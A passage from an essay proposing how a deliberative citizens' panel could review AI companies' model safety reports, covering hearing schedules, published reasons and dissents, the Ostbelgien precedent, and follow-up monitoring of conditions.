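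OpenAI published its reports on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 only eleven weeks apart, so a panel that took six weeks on each would have spent more than half its time on one company. A law could limit full hearings to models that cross a stated capability threshold, or set up several panels. Either would be better than cutting the supervised reading, which took one afternoon and uncovered the main error.

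The panel publishes its reasons a week after the vote, with the inventory attached. It reports both votes, so outsiders can see that at least six members changed their minds after seeing the confidential evidence. The panel can explain the counting error fully because the details would not help an attacker. It also admits that it relied on the virologists' reading of two answers that no member saw in full.

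The 13 members who voted against write a two-page dissent. Eight of them think that a company that miscounted its own failures should not get the benefit of the doubt, and five think the trial with novices was too small. There is a precedent in Ostbelgien, where assemblies pass minority opinions to parliament along with their recommendations. The challenger checks the dissent for dangerous details, but the company has no say in its wording. Where a dissenter relies on something secret, the dissent cites its inventory number so that a later reviewer with access can look it up.

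If the panel could only advise, an official might overrule either side. Ostbelgien's parliament must publicly give specific reasons whenever it rejects a recommendation, and an official who overruled an AI panel could have the same duty. Someone would also have to monitor the conditions after the panel ended. Junius found that many Ostbelgien participants had little energy left to follow up their own recommendations, and that those who did follow up were mostly older, highly educated men. The organisers should therefore pay the challenger to report on the conditions every month, and pay a few members, drawn by lot, to read the reports.
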